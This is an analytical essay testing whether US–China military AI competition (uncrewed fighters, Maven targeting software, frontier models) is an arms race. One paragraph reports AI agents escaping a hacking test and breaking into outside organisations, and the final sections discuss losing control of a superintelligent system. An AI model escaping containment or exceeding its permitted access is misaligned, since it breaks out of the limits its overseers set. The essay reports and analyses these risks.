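Other evidence makes that doubtful. The GJ-11 in the parade was a mock-up, according to TWZ. Fifteen months later, one of the paraded drones reappeared at Zhuhai, still without a public designation (Liang, 2026, *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*). Chinese internet users were guessing whether the drones at the show were wingmen, scouts or practice targets. China could be mass-producing a drone that it rarely shows, but a general's description of a parade is weak evidence that it is.

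### Did either side respond to the other?

If the United States had reacted to the parade, its plans should have changed afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists a request of $2.58 billion for CCAs, far more than the year before. However, the Pentagon had planned a similar jump in its 2025 budget documents, according to the January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025):

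- Planned rise from fiscal 2026 to 2027: $1,654.6 million / $494.9 million ≈ 3.3
- Actual rise in the funding sought: $2,580 million / $804.4 million ≈ 3.2

The planned figures cover only research, while the later ones include purchases, so the amounts aren't directly comparable. The research request for 2027 was $1.4 billion, which was below the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). Even so, most of the increase was planned before China held its parade.

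The figure of 1,000 CCAs also came from American planners, who assumed two for each of 500 advanced fighters. The calculation does not depend on how many combat drones China has.

The new target of 500 by 2032 is more plausibly a response to China's drones, because it came a year after the parade and would speed up the programme. But in the same year the administration asked for more drones of almost every kind, through DAWG and other offices. Linking the target to China's drones would require evidence such as an official paper that cites them.

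American officials cite China as a reason for the programme. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said the production contracts would help the United States "stay ahead of the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's usual term for China. The Congressional Research Service describes the problem as China's long-range missiles and air defences, which make it harder for American fighters to control the sky. On this account, the United States would want the CCA in response to those weapons even if China had never flown the GJ-11.

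China can't have started the GJ-11 in response to the CCA programme, because the prototype flew ten years before the US Air Force described its plans for 1,000 aircraft. Earlier American experiments may have influenced it, though. The United States has no publicly known equivalent of the GJ-11, which is a large gap for two countries said to be matching each other's aircraft types. TWZ finds the American lack of interest in flying-wing combat drones puzzling.

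Chinese state media also present their country's designs as original. At Zhuhai in December 2026, a state-owned company showed models of a light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept* (Fan and Liang, 2026) cites a Chinese expert who said there was no known precedent for building both on one production line. The fighter is still a concept, but it isn't a copy of the American approach.

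### Why the aircraft look alike

The best evidence of copying is the FH-97 family, made by Feihong, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The 2021 model closely resembled the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, which had flown two years earlier. The 2022 FH-97A looked like the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for Australia. Inside Unmanned Systems calls both clear imitations. The FH-97A that appeared in December 2026 looks considerably different from the 2022 model.

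The copied shape does not by itself show that China was responding to American purchases, though. Feihong showed those models at a trade fair, where a familiar design may help attract customers. They would be evidence of reciprocity if the Chinese air force had ordered the drone because the Americans were buying theirs, but no such order is public.

Aita also noticed that one of the paraded drones closely resembled the YFQ-42A. The American aircraft first flew on 27 August 2025, one week before the parade, so its flight can't have inspired the Chinese design. But General Atomics based the YFQ-42A on an earlier experimental aircraft, the XQ-67A, which flew in February 2024. Chinese designers therefore had about eighteen months to study the XQ-67A, which is enough time to build a mock-up but perhaps not to develop a working jet.

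The two countries could also have arrived at similar aircraft independently. Both have expensive fighters they don't want to lose to long-range missiles, and sending a cheaper aircraft ahead is a fairly obvious solution. Stealth also limits the choice of shapes. An air intake on top of the body is harder for ground radar to detect, and missiles reflect less radar if the aircraft carries them inside.

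Interest from other countries, which don't all have the same enemy, supports this explanation. Russia, India, Turkey and France are working on flying-wing combat drones, according to TWZ, and the Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Some Chinese designers probably copied what they saw, but a shared problem and shared technology explain why countries wanted such aircraft.

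In the naval race, Churchill could count the battleships Germany planned to keep ready and adjust the British fleet to match. American planners have no comparable figure for Chinese drones. Three GJ-11s on a runway in Tibet show only that China has at least three. Chinese planners are better informed because the U.S. Air Force announces its targets and contracts for drones. The United States is therefore more likely than China to respond to a guess, and the security dilemma gives it a reason to guess high. Aita's reading of the parade shows how this can happen.

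### What the pair passes

The US and Chinese uncrewed fighters meet the test of rivalry for the same reasons as the two countries' wider military AI programmes. They meet the test of a military object more clearly, because they are combat aircraft, while the wider programmes also include fog forecasts and training budgets. Whether they are autonomous weapons is unproven, because neither country has disclosed how much choice the software will have over targets.

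American spending on CCAs has grown unusually fast, though from a small base. The funding is also more secure than most of DAWG's request because all of it is in the regular budget. House appropriators approved $2.54 billion, and the two chambers' policy bills would authorise $2.44 billion and $2.58 billion.

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are not yet displacing crewed fighters in the United States. The Pentagon requested about eight times as much money for the F-35 as for CCAs. The Air Force had 1,098 fighters in May 2026, fewer than the 1,145 the law requires, and both policy bills would exclude CCAs from that count. New Chinese uncrewed types have appeared quickly, but growth in their numbers or in spending on them is unproven.

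Reciprocity is unproven in both directions. The United States does have an external motive, since its main stated problem is Chinese missiles and air defences, but it also wants CCAs because crewed fighters have become so expensive. China's motive is less certain. Outsiders first saw the GJ-11 away from test sites at a base near the disputed border with India, and Feihong may be designing partly for export. No public evidence shows that the prospect of facing American fighters in a war over Taiwan drove China's decisions about these particular aircraft, though it would be a strong reason to want such drones.

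## AI systems for targeting and command

Outsiders can see almost nothing of the decision-support software that commanders use, whereas they can photograph an uncrewed fighter on a runway. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, lists China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and the United States as countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting. The American Maven Smart System is much better documented than the other countries' systems.

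### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, initially by using it to search drone video. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, a software platform, grew out of the project.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the platform first collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models then search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check these labels. When a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, based on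 distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

Large language models now let users query this data in ordinary English. They also summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude did this work during the war with Iran, though the Pentagon has since moved to replace it.

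People still choose the targets, but they may choose from a list drawn up by software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can ask for a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover such software.

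### Maven's growth and performance

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to over $1 billion. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, about 4 percent of its request for DAWG.

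James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, and linked the rise to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war may have mattered less than that suggests, since the number of users grew about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after it.

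Maven has continued to spread. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Weeks (2026) reports in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* that Poland signed a five-year contract for the software on 27 November, worth about $300 million.

Estimates of how much faster Maven makes targeting vary enormously. Some of the best known come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system in a series of exercises described in CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. The largest estimate comes from Palantir's chief technology officer, quoted in an opinion piece in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. He said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026.

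| What improved | Who makes the claim | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours of a war | CSIS | 10 times |
| Speed of targeting, from computer vision and then language models | An anonymous American intelligence official, quoted by CSIS | 10 × 5 = 50 times |
| Staff needed to match the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war | CSET | 2,000 / 20 = 100 times |
| Analyst time to prepare 1,000 targets | Palantir, quoted by Rudaw | About 650 to 1,300 times |

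The claimed gains differ partly because they measure different things. Palantir also has a product to sell, and an exercise is easier than a war. Even the lowest figure, a tenfold gain, is doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening of the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. American forces had no Maven in 2003, so a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with a campaign only twice as large, unless Cooper was measuring something other than targets.

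Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. CSIS believes that Maven has improved dramatically since its 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy rate.

### The war with Iran

The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike all 13,000. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported that during the war that spring, both the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how well the system was working.

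The number of strikes is a poor measure of what Maven contributed. Central Command had built its list of Iranian targets over decades. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military now uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The pace of the bombing also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available.

Some of the reported numbers are also unreliable. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, including 2,000 from xAI's language model Grok. But on 5 March, a day after those 96 hours ended, Central Command's total was just over 2,000. The higher figure may include Israeli strikes.

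Much of the debate about Maven concerns a school in the Iranian city of Minab. An American missile hit it on the first day and killed at least 157 people, including 120 children. The site had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

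In the first accounts, in March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list rather than the software. By September, Pentagon investigators were also blaming overreliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

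These accounts are compatible. People left an error in a database, software may have passed it on, and some of the people who could have caught it thought the software would. The lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this is how such systems do harm. Checking a target takes time, and faster systems remove the pauses in which someone might have doubted it.

But the strike on the school is a better example of misplaced trust than of haste. The school was on a list of planned targets, which reviewers normally check again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The reviewers may have had enough time but not the right information. Albergotti thinks software that compared old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

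### Chinese, Ukrainian and Russian systems

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model, as demonstrated but not deployed. According to Reuters, Chinese researchers with military ties built it in 2024 on an early version of Llama, a publicly released model from the American company Meta. Chinese military buyers have since turned to domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on procurement notices that named DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This comparison does not show whether the assessments were any good or whether a Chinese commander has ever used them.

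Ukraine's Delta, which has been through much harder tests, puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers onto a shared digital map, so that a unit can see what its neighbours have found. Much of its value comes from sharing information quickly, which doesn't require AI. The Avengers software, which scans drone video, is closer to Maven's computer vision. Its 12,000 detections a week, or about 1,700 a day, can't be compared with the number of American strikes, because a detection is only a possible target.

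Very little is publicly known about Russian AI systems for targeting and command. Most of the evidence about Russian military AI comes from drones that crashed in Ukraine. Command software stays at headquarters, where Ukrainian investigators can't examine it, so its absence from public lists is weak evidence that Russia lacks it.

### Why the five tests are hard to apply

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' table shows how hard it is to count software. Of its seven entries for command and control, five are American, one is Israeli and one is Chinese. Three of the American entries, Project Maven, Palantir's AI platform and the 18th Airborne Corps' system, largely describe one system, because Maven uses Palantir's platform for its language models and the corps developed its methods on Maven. Comparing the totals would therefore greatly exaggerate the American lead.

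Attacks that used AI are also hard to count. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, asked the American military about a man who died in American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A spokesperson said the military couldn't tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If the military that carried out a strike doesn't know, a foreign government has little chance of finding out.

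Spending on Maven is also hard to track because several offices have paid for it. One bought the software licences, while another, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, produced the computer-vision models. The Army's research laboratory had a separate contract to improve the system, according to Defense One (2026). The 2027 budget request combines Maven with another programme. The Pentagon was due to make Maven a formal programme with its own place in the budget by the end of September 2026, which should make later US spending easier to track.

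These problems affect some of the five tests more than others. Rivalry is as clear here as for drones. The military object is less clear, because Maven helps commanders order strikes but also processes requests to share intelligence with allies. Maven's user numbers have grown abnormally fast by almost any standard, but nobody outside China or Russia has comparable figures for their systems. The evidence for external motive is mixed. American officials want an advantage over enemies in general, but the problems CSIS says Maven was meant to solve were mostly internal, such as too much video for analysts to watch and computers that couldn't exchange data.

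Secrecy makes it especially hard to establish that rivals are responding to each other. A Chinese general who wants to match Maven doesn't know how accurate it is, and would have to rely on American speeches and company advertising. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that policymakers with so little information may overestimate AI weapons for fear of investing too little. They write that such investments "risk becoming reciprocal responses among rivals", but don't claim that they already are.

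### Do rivals push each other to decide faster?

Scharre's idea of a race in speed should apply most to command software, since saving time is one of its main purposes. Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools let his officers decide "faster than the enemy can react". Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that a system makes an adversary obsolete when it cuts the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article published by Marine Corps University, gives the need to act first as a reason to use AI in planning.

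All three want to be faster than an opponent, but none identifies an opponent who is already faster. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo that made Maven a formal programme. Its aim, to "maintain our data-driven decision advantage", implies that he thought the United States was ahead. Cooper was describing a war against Iran, which is not a leader in military AI.

The Chinese evidence comes a little closer to showing a reaction to a rival's system. The PLA writers who recommended Delta as a model wanted faster decisions, but they were responding to a foreign war, not to an American system. The Iran campaign has since publicly demonstrated Maven to Chinese planners, so Chinese orders for command software after March 2026 are the obvious place to look for a reaction.

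Targeting can also get faster without losing human judgement. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did nine-tenths of the gathering in a 100-hour job, the job would take 9.7 + 3 = 12.7 hours, almost eight times as fast, with the same amount of analysis. If it did all the gathering, the job would take 3 hours, about 33 times as fast. Any larger gain, including the 50-fold one that the intelligence official claimed, would require spending less time on analysis. Cukor's percentages are rough, but they suggest that the first large gains may be fairly harmless and later ones less so.

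The Pentagon hasn't published how long its officers spend on each target, so outsiders can't tell whether reviews have become shorter. The ambitions for these systems are worrying. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a CSET report on the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Some of those decisions would be about strikes, though many would be about less serious matters.

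The most specific account of hurried review comes from Israel, which is not part of the rivalries examined here. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on software called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. His main sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. He wrote that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Hamas had no comparable software, so if the officers were right, demand for more targets can make a human decision a formality even without pressure to keep up with a rival's AI.

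US Central Command recently strengthened its review of planned targets after the Minab strike, and Maven gained functions that flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven still can't correct the military's main databases by itself. An American mistake, rather than a rival's actions, prompted the changes, which may slow some strikes.

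But those changes may not survive a war against a stronger enemy. Iran couldn't take advantage if American commanders spent another hour on a planned target, but China might sink a ship in that time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, argues that operators are most likely to trust autonomy too much in the conditions where it is most useful. The paper recommends that Congress require human involvement in decisions to kill.

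*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China and other countries had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. This resembles the race in speed that Scharre feared. However, the systems in the game could act by themselves, while a person must still order the strike when Maven or its known counterparts are used.

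## Competition over frontier AI models, put to the same tests

Maven's users query military data through language models that companies also sell to law firms and students. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI make them in the United States, and DeepSeek is one of their Chinese competitors. People who talk about an AI arms race often mean this competition rather than drones, so the same five tests should apply to it.

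### Investment and customers

Five American companies planned up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's owner Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Much of this money is for data centres and chips, though some is probably for buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. The list omits OpenAI and Anthropic.

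The Pentagon's direct purchases are tiny by comparison. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Defence appropriations requested for fiscal 2027 | $1,073 billion |
| Capital spending by the five companies in 2026 | up to $828 billion |
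| All American military AI, at Scharre's rough 1 percent of the defence budget | about $10 billion |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network, requested for fiscal 2027 | $2.3 billion |
| The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 | up to $0.8 billion |

The five companies are investing about a thousand times the combined ceiling of the four contracts. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Pentagon also pays for frontier models through other suppliers, such as Palantir. But even if the whole $10 billion for military AI went to frontier models, it would be little more than 1 percent of the companies' investment.

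The US government has asked its armed forces to use more AI without budgeting much money for it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order and a memorandum that told government and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the White House asked Congress later that month for $87.6 billion in emergency money, mostly for defence, but included nothing specifically for the AI software those directives require. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey discloses working for a company that sells planning software to the military, but the claim about the budget request is easy to check.

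Most of the demand therefore has to come from companies and consumers, who use the models for ordinary work such as writing and programming. Anthropic says that being blacklisted by the Pentagon cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the most it could have earned from its 2025 contract. It was suing, so it had reason to make the damage sound large, but a company that depended on military orders couldn't have made that claim.

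Investors also influence spending on AI in a way they don't influence spending on a navy. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. If customers don't appear, the companies will eventually have to build less, regardless of what China does.

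### Rivals in the same country

The growth is certainly abnormal. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That one quarter equalled 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Their forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, so the average growth over two years, taking the middle of that range, is:

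(730 / 250)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 71 percent a year

This is about seven times Wallace's threshold for an arms race, and a small starting point can't explain it, because the spending began at $250 billion. But Wallace measured military spending in rival countries, and these are four private budgets in one country. Even an equally steep rise in China would show a race in investment rather than in arms.

Reciprocity is easier to suspect among the American companies than between the United States and China. From January to October 2026, Amazon and Google each raised their spending forecasts for the year by $20 billion. Meta raised the middle of its range by $15 billion, and Microsoft went from an estimated $140 billion or more to $170 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez treats Microsoft's spending as an example of what it takes to keep up. Each company may be building more because the others are, though all four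 could also be responding to the same rise in demand. When two armies buy the same drone in the same year, it is similarly hard to tell whether they are responding to each other or to a shared cause.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the competition in similar terms in September 2026. He wanted the Pentagon to use several models because the leader changes every month, or even every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The models he named all come from American companies. A better model from OpenAI is an immediate commercial threat to Google, whether or not there is a Chinese competitor.

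Showing reciprocity between the two countries would require evidence that a Chinese developer changed its plans because of an American model, or the reverse, and that military rivalry was the reason. Chinese companies surely study American releases, but other American companies do too, so this alone is not evidence of an arms race.

### Beating China, and breaking into computers

Governments express the rivalry that is missing from the companies' accounts. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States race to "artificial general intelligence" through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after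 Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the president and his staff suggested the name would help the government speed up the technology to counter America's adversaries.

The new name did not change any regulations or reflect a technical advance. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities. The order is good evidence that American officials believe they are in a contest with foreign rivals, but very weak evidence that they are spending or building anything because of that contest.

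The models come closest to being weapons when they break into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude got into at least three other organisations in a similar experiment. Neither company meant to attack anyone, but a hostile government would value the same skill. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said he expected AI to spread faster in cyberwarfare than in other kinds of war, because cyberwarfare already takes place inside computers and doesn't depend on physical logistics.

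The test of whether something is a military object was easy to apply to battleships because they had no civilian use. With frontier models, the answer depends on what the user asks for, and most users aren't asking for a cyberattack. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in.

The US government nevertheless began to treat some models as security risks in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model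 Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

These controls bring frontier models closer to arms, because governments have long restricted exports of weapons but rarely those of office software. They fit less well with an all-out race, since a government mainly worried about falling behind China would be reluctant to take its own country's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. Officials could reply that keeping a dangerous capability away from rivals also helps a country stay ahead.

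### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The two competitions overlap most directly in the contracts of July 2025. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from combat to logistics. The Pentagon now runs tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks. According to Biddle, it also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the tool would seldom decline a request.

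Much of the use is more mundane. GenAI.mil, a portal for military staff, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is about seventeen times as many as Maven, though the count may include people who logged in only once. Two more companies' models were added that August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). One official complained that the portal couldn't work inside an email inbox. With a paid subscription to Claude, the same official could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems.

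The Pentagon's worst dispute with a supplier was over how the military could use its models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred two uses of Claude, autonomous killing in war and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

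The courts then disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, ruling that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. Anthropic argued that AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It has asked the appeals court to reconsider, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

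The government itself was divided. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The dispute supports talk of a race in one way, because the Pentagon cared enough about unrestricted use to give up a supplier whose models its systems already depended on. By 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ended, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, though his position gave him reason to say so.

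But the public arguments were about who controls a product after the sale, and whether it would fail when the American military used it. A defence ministry could dislike a contractor's conditions even without a rivalry with China. The quick replacement also suggests that several American models were close substitutes for the Pentagon's purposes, whereas no navy could have exchanged one *Dreadnought* for another in six months.

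### Models that anyone can download

Limits on use matter much less for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it or refuse a customer. Chinese researchers with military ties built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, and Chinese military procurement notices have since named DeepSeek.

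Llama's release is unusual for an arms race, because Meta paid to develop the model and then gave it to everyone, including people who work for the PLA. A state doesn't have to match its rival's spending if it can download the result. The use of Llama also doesn't show that Chinese researchers were responding to an American military programme, since the model was free and they would have had reason to use it anyway.

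Open weights make the commercial competition more relevant to war because armed forces, like businesses, get every improvement in a published model for free. The PLA could therefore benefit from the competition between AI companies even if neither government ordered any models. But the published evidence covers only prototypes and purchases, and doesn't show that a Chinese commander has gained anything from them.

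### The case for decisive advantage

These tests may miss what matters. Continued work on frontier models might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. If the first country to build one could defeat every other armed force, its rivals' drone stockpiles would hardly matter. The competition over frontier models would then be far more important than the competition over military AI and autonomous weapons, even if it poorly fits a definition of an arms race that was written for battleships.

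Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence would give an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In 2024 Amodei called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". People who hold this view tend to think the United States must develop such AI first, because losing would leave it at China's mercy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it leads to a different conclusion. For the premise to hold, they argue, the new system must bring a very sudden leap in military power, because other countries could otherwise catch up, or see the danger coming and interfere. It must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities in return is not helpless. Finally, governments must understand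 this and care most about their own survival.

If those things are true, a race could start the war that it was meant to help the United States win. China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might judge a limited conventional or cyber attack less risky than waiting. China could instead steal the model and keep pace, which would eliminate the American lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid these outcomes. China might not understand what was at stake, in which case there would be no one to race. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might believe that it could win, but then the race would be very close and leave no time to spare for safety.

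The winner could also lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI did provide a decisive advantage. A system that could overpower the Chinese military could presumably overpower the American one too. Such an advantage would also require a sudden leap, perhaps from AI improving AI, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.

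Success would also give whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans. That would make a coup much easier, so a race fought to protect democracy from authoritarian rule could end democracy in the United States.

### A question of payoffs

Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that countries can avoid this race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example uses the numbers below, with the American payoff first in each cell. (Their own table, read in this order, swaps the two mixed outcomes and would make restraint best in every case, which isn't what their text describes.)

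| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. On average, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 percent. The United States would need only a little trust in China, so inspections could be far from perfect.

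The numbers are only an illustration, though, and the result is sensitive to them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would also show restraint. If racing alone were worth 12, because American leaders were confident they could control the system and dominate the world with it, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The argument therefore depends on whether governments believe in the dangers, and the people most eager to race probably believe in them least.

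In another of the paper's examples, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20 percent. If it regards those outcomes as equally bad, it will race. An agreement that cut the Chinese chance to 5 percent would reverse that decision, even though some danger would remain. The United States would also decide not to race if it believed that racing added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of a ruinous war.

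### Objections from both directions

Scharre gives a reason to doubt the premise. He told Rodriguez that in most military revolutions, getting the technology first matters less than finding the best ways to use it. He also expects the shift to warfare at machine speed to take decades. The official who worked twelve times as fast at home as at the Pentagon is a small example of how far use can lag behind invention. Katzke and Futerman agree that a gradual technology wouldn't give its first owner a decisive advantage. A sudden leap would be different, and the evidence from past military revolutions and today's office software doesn't rule one out.

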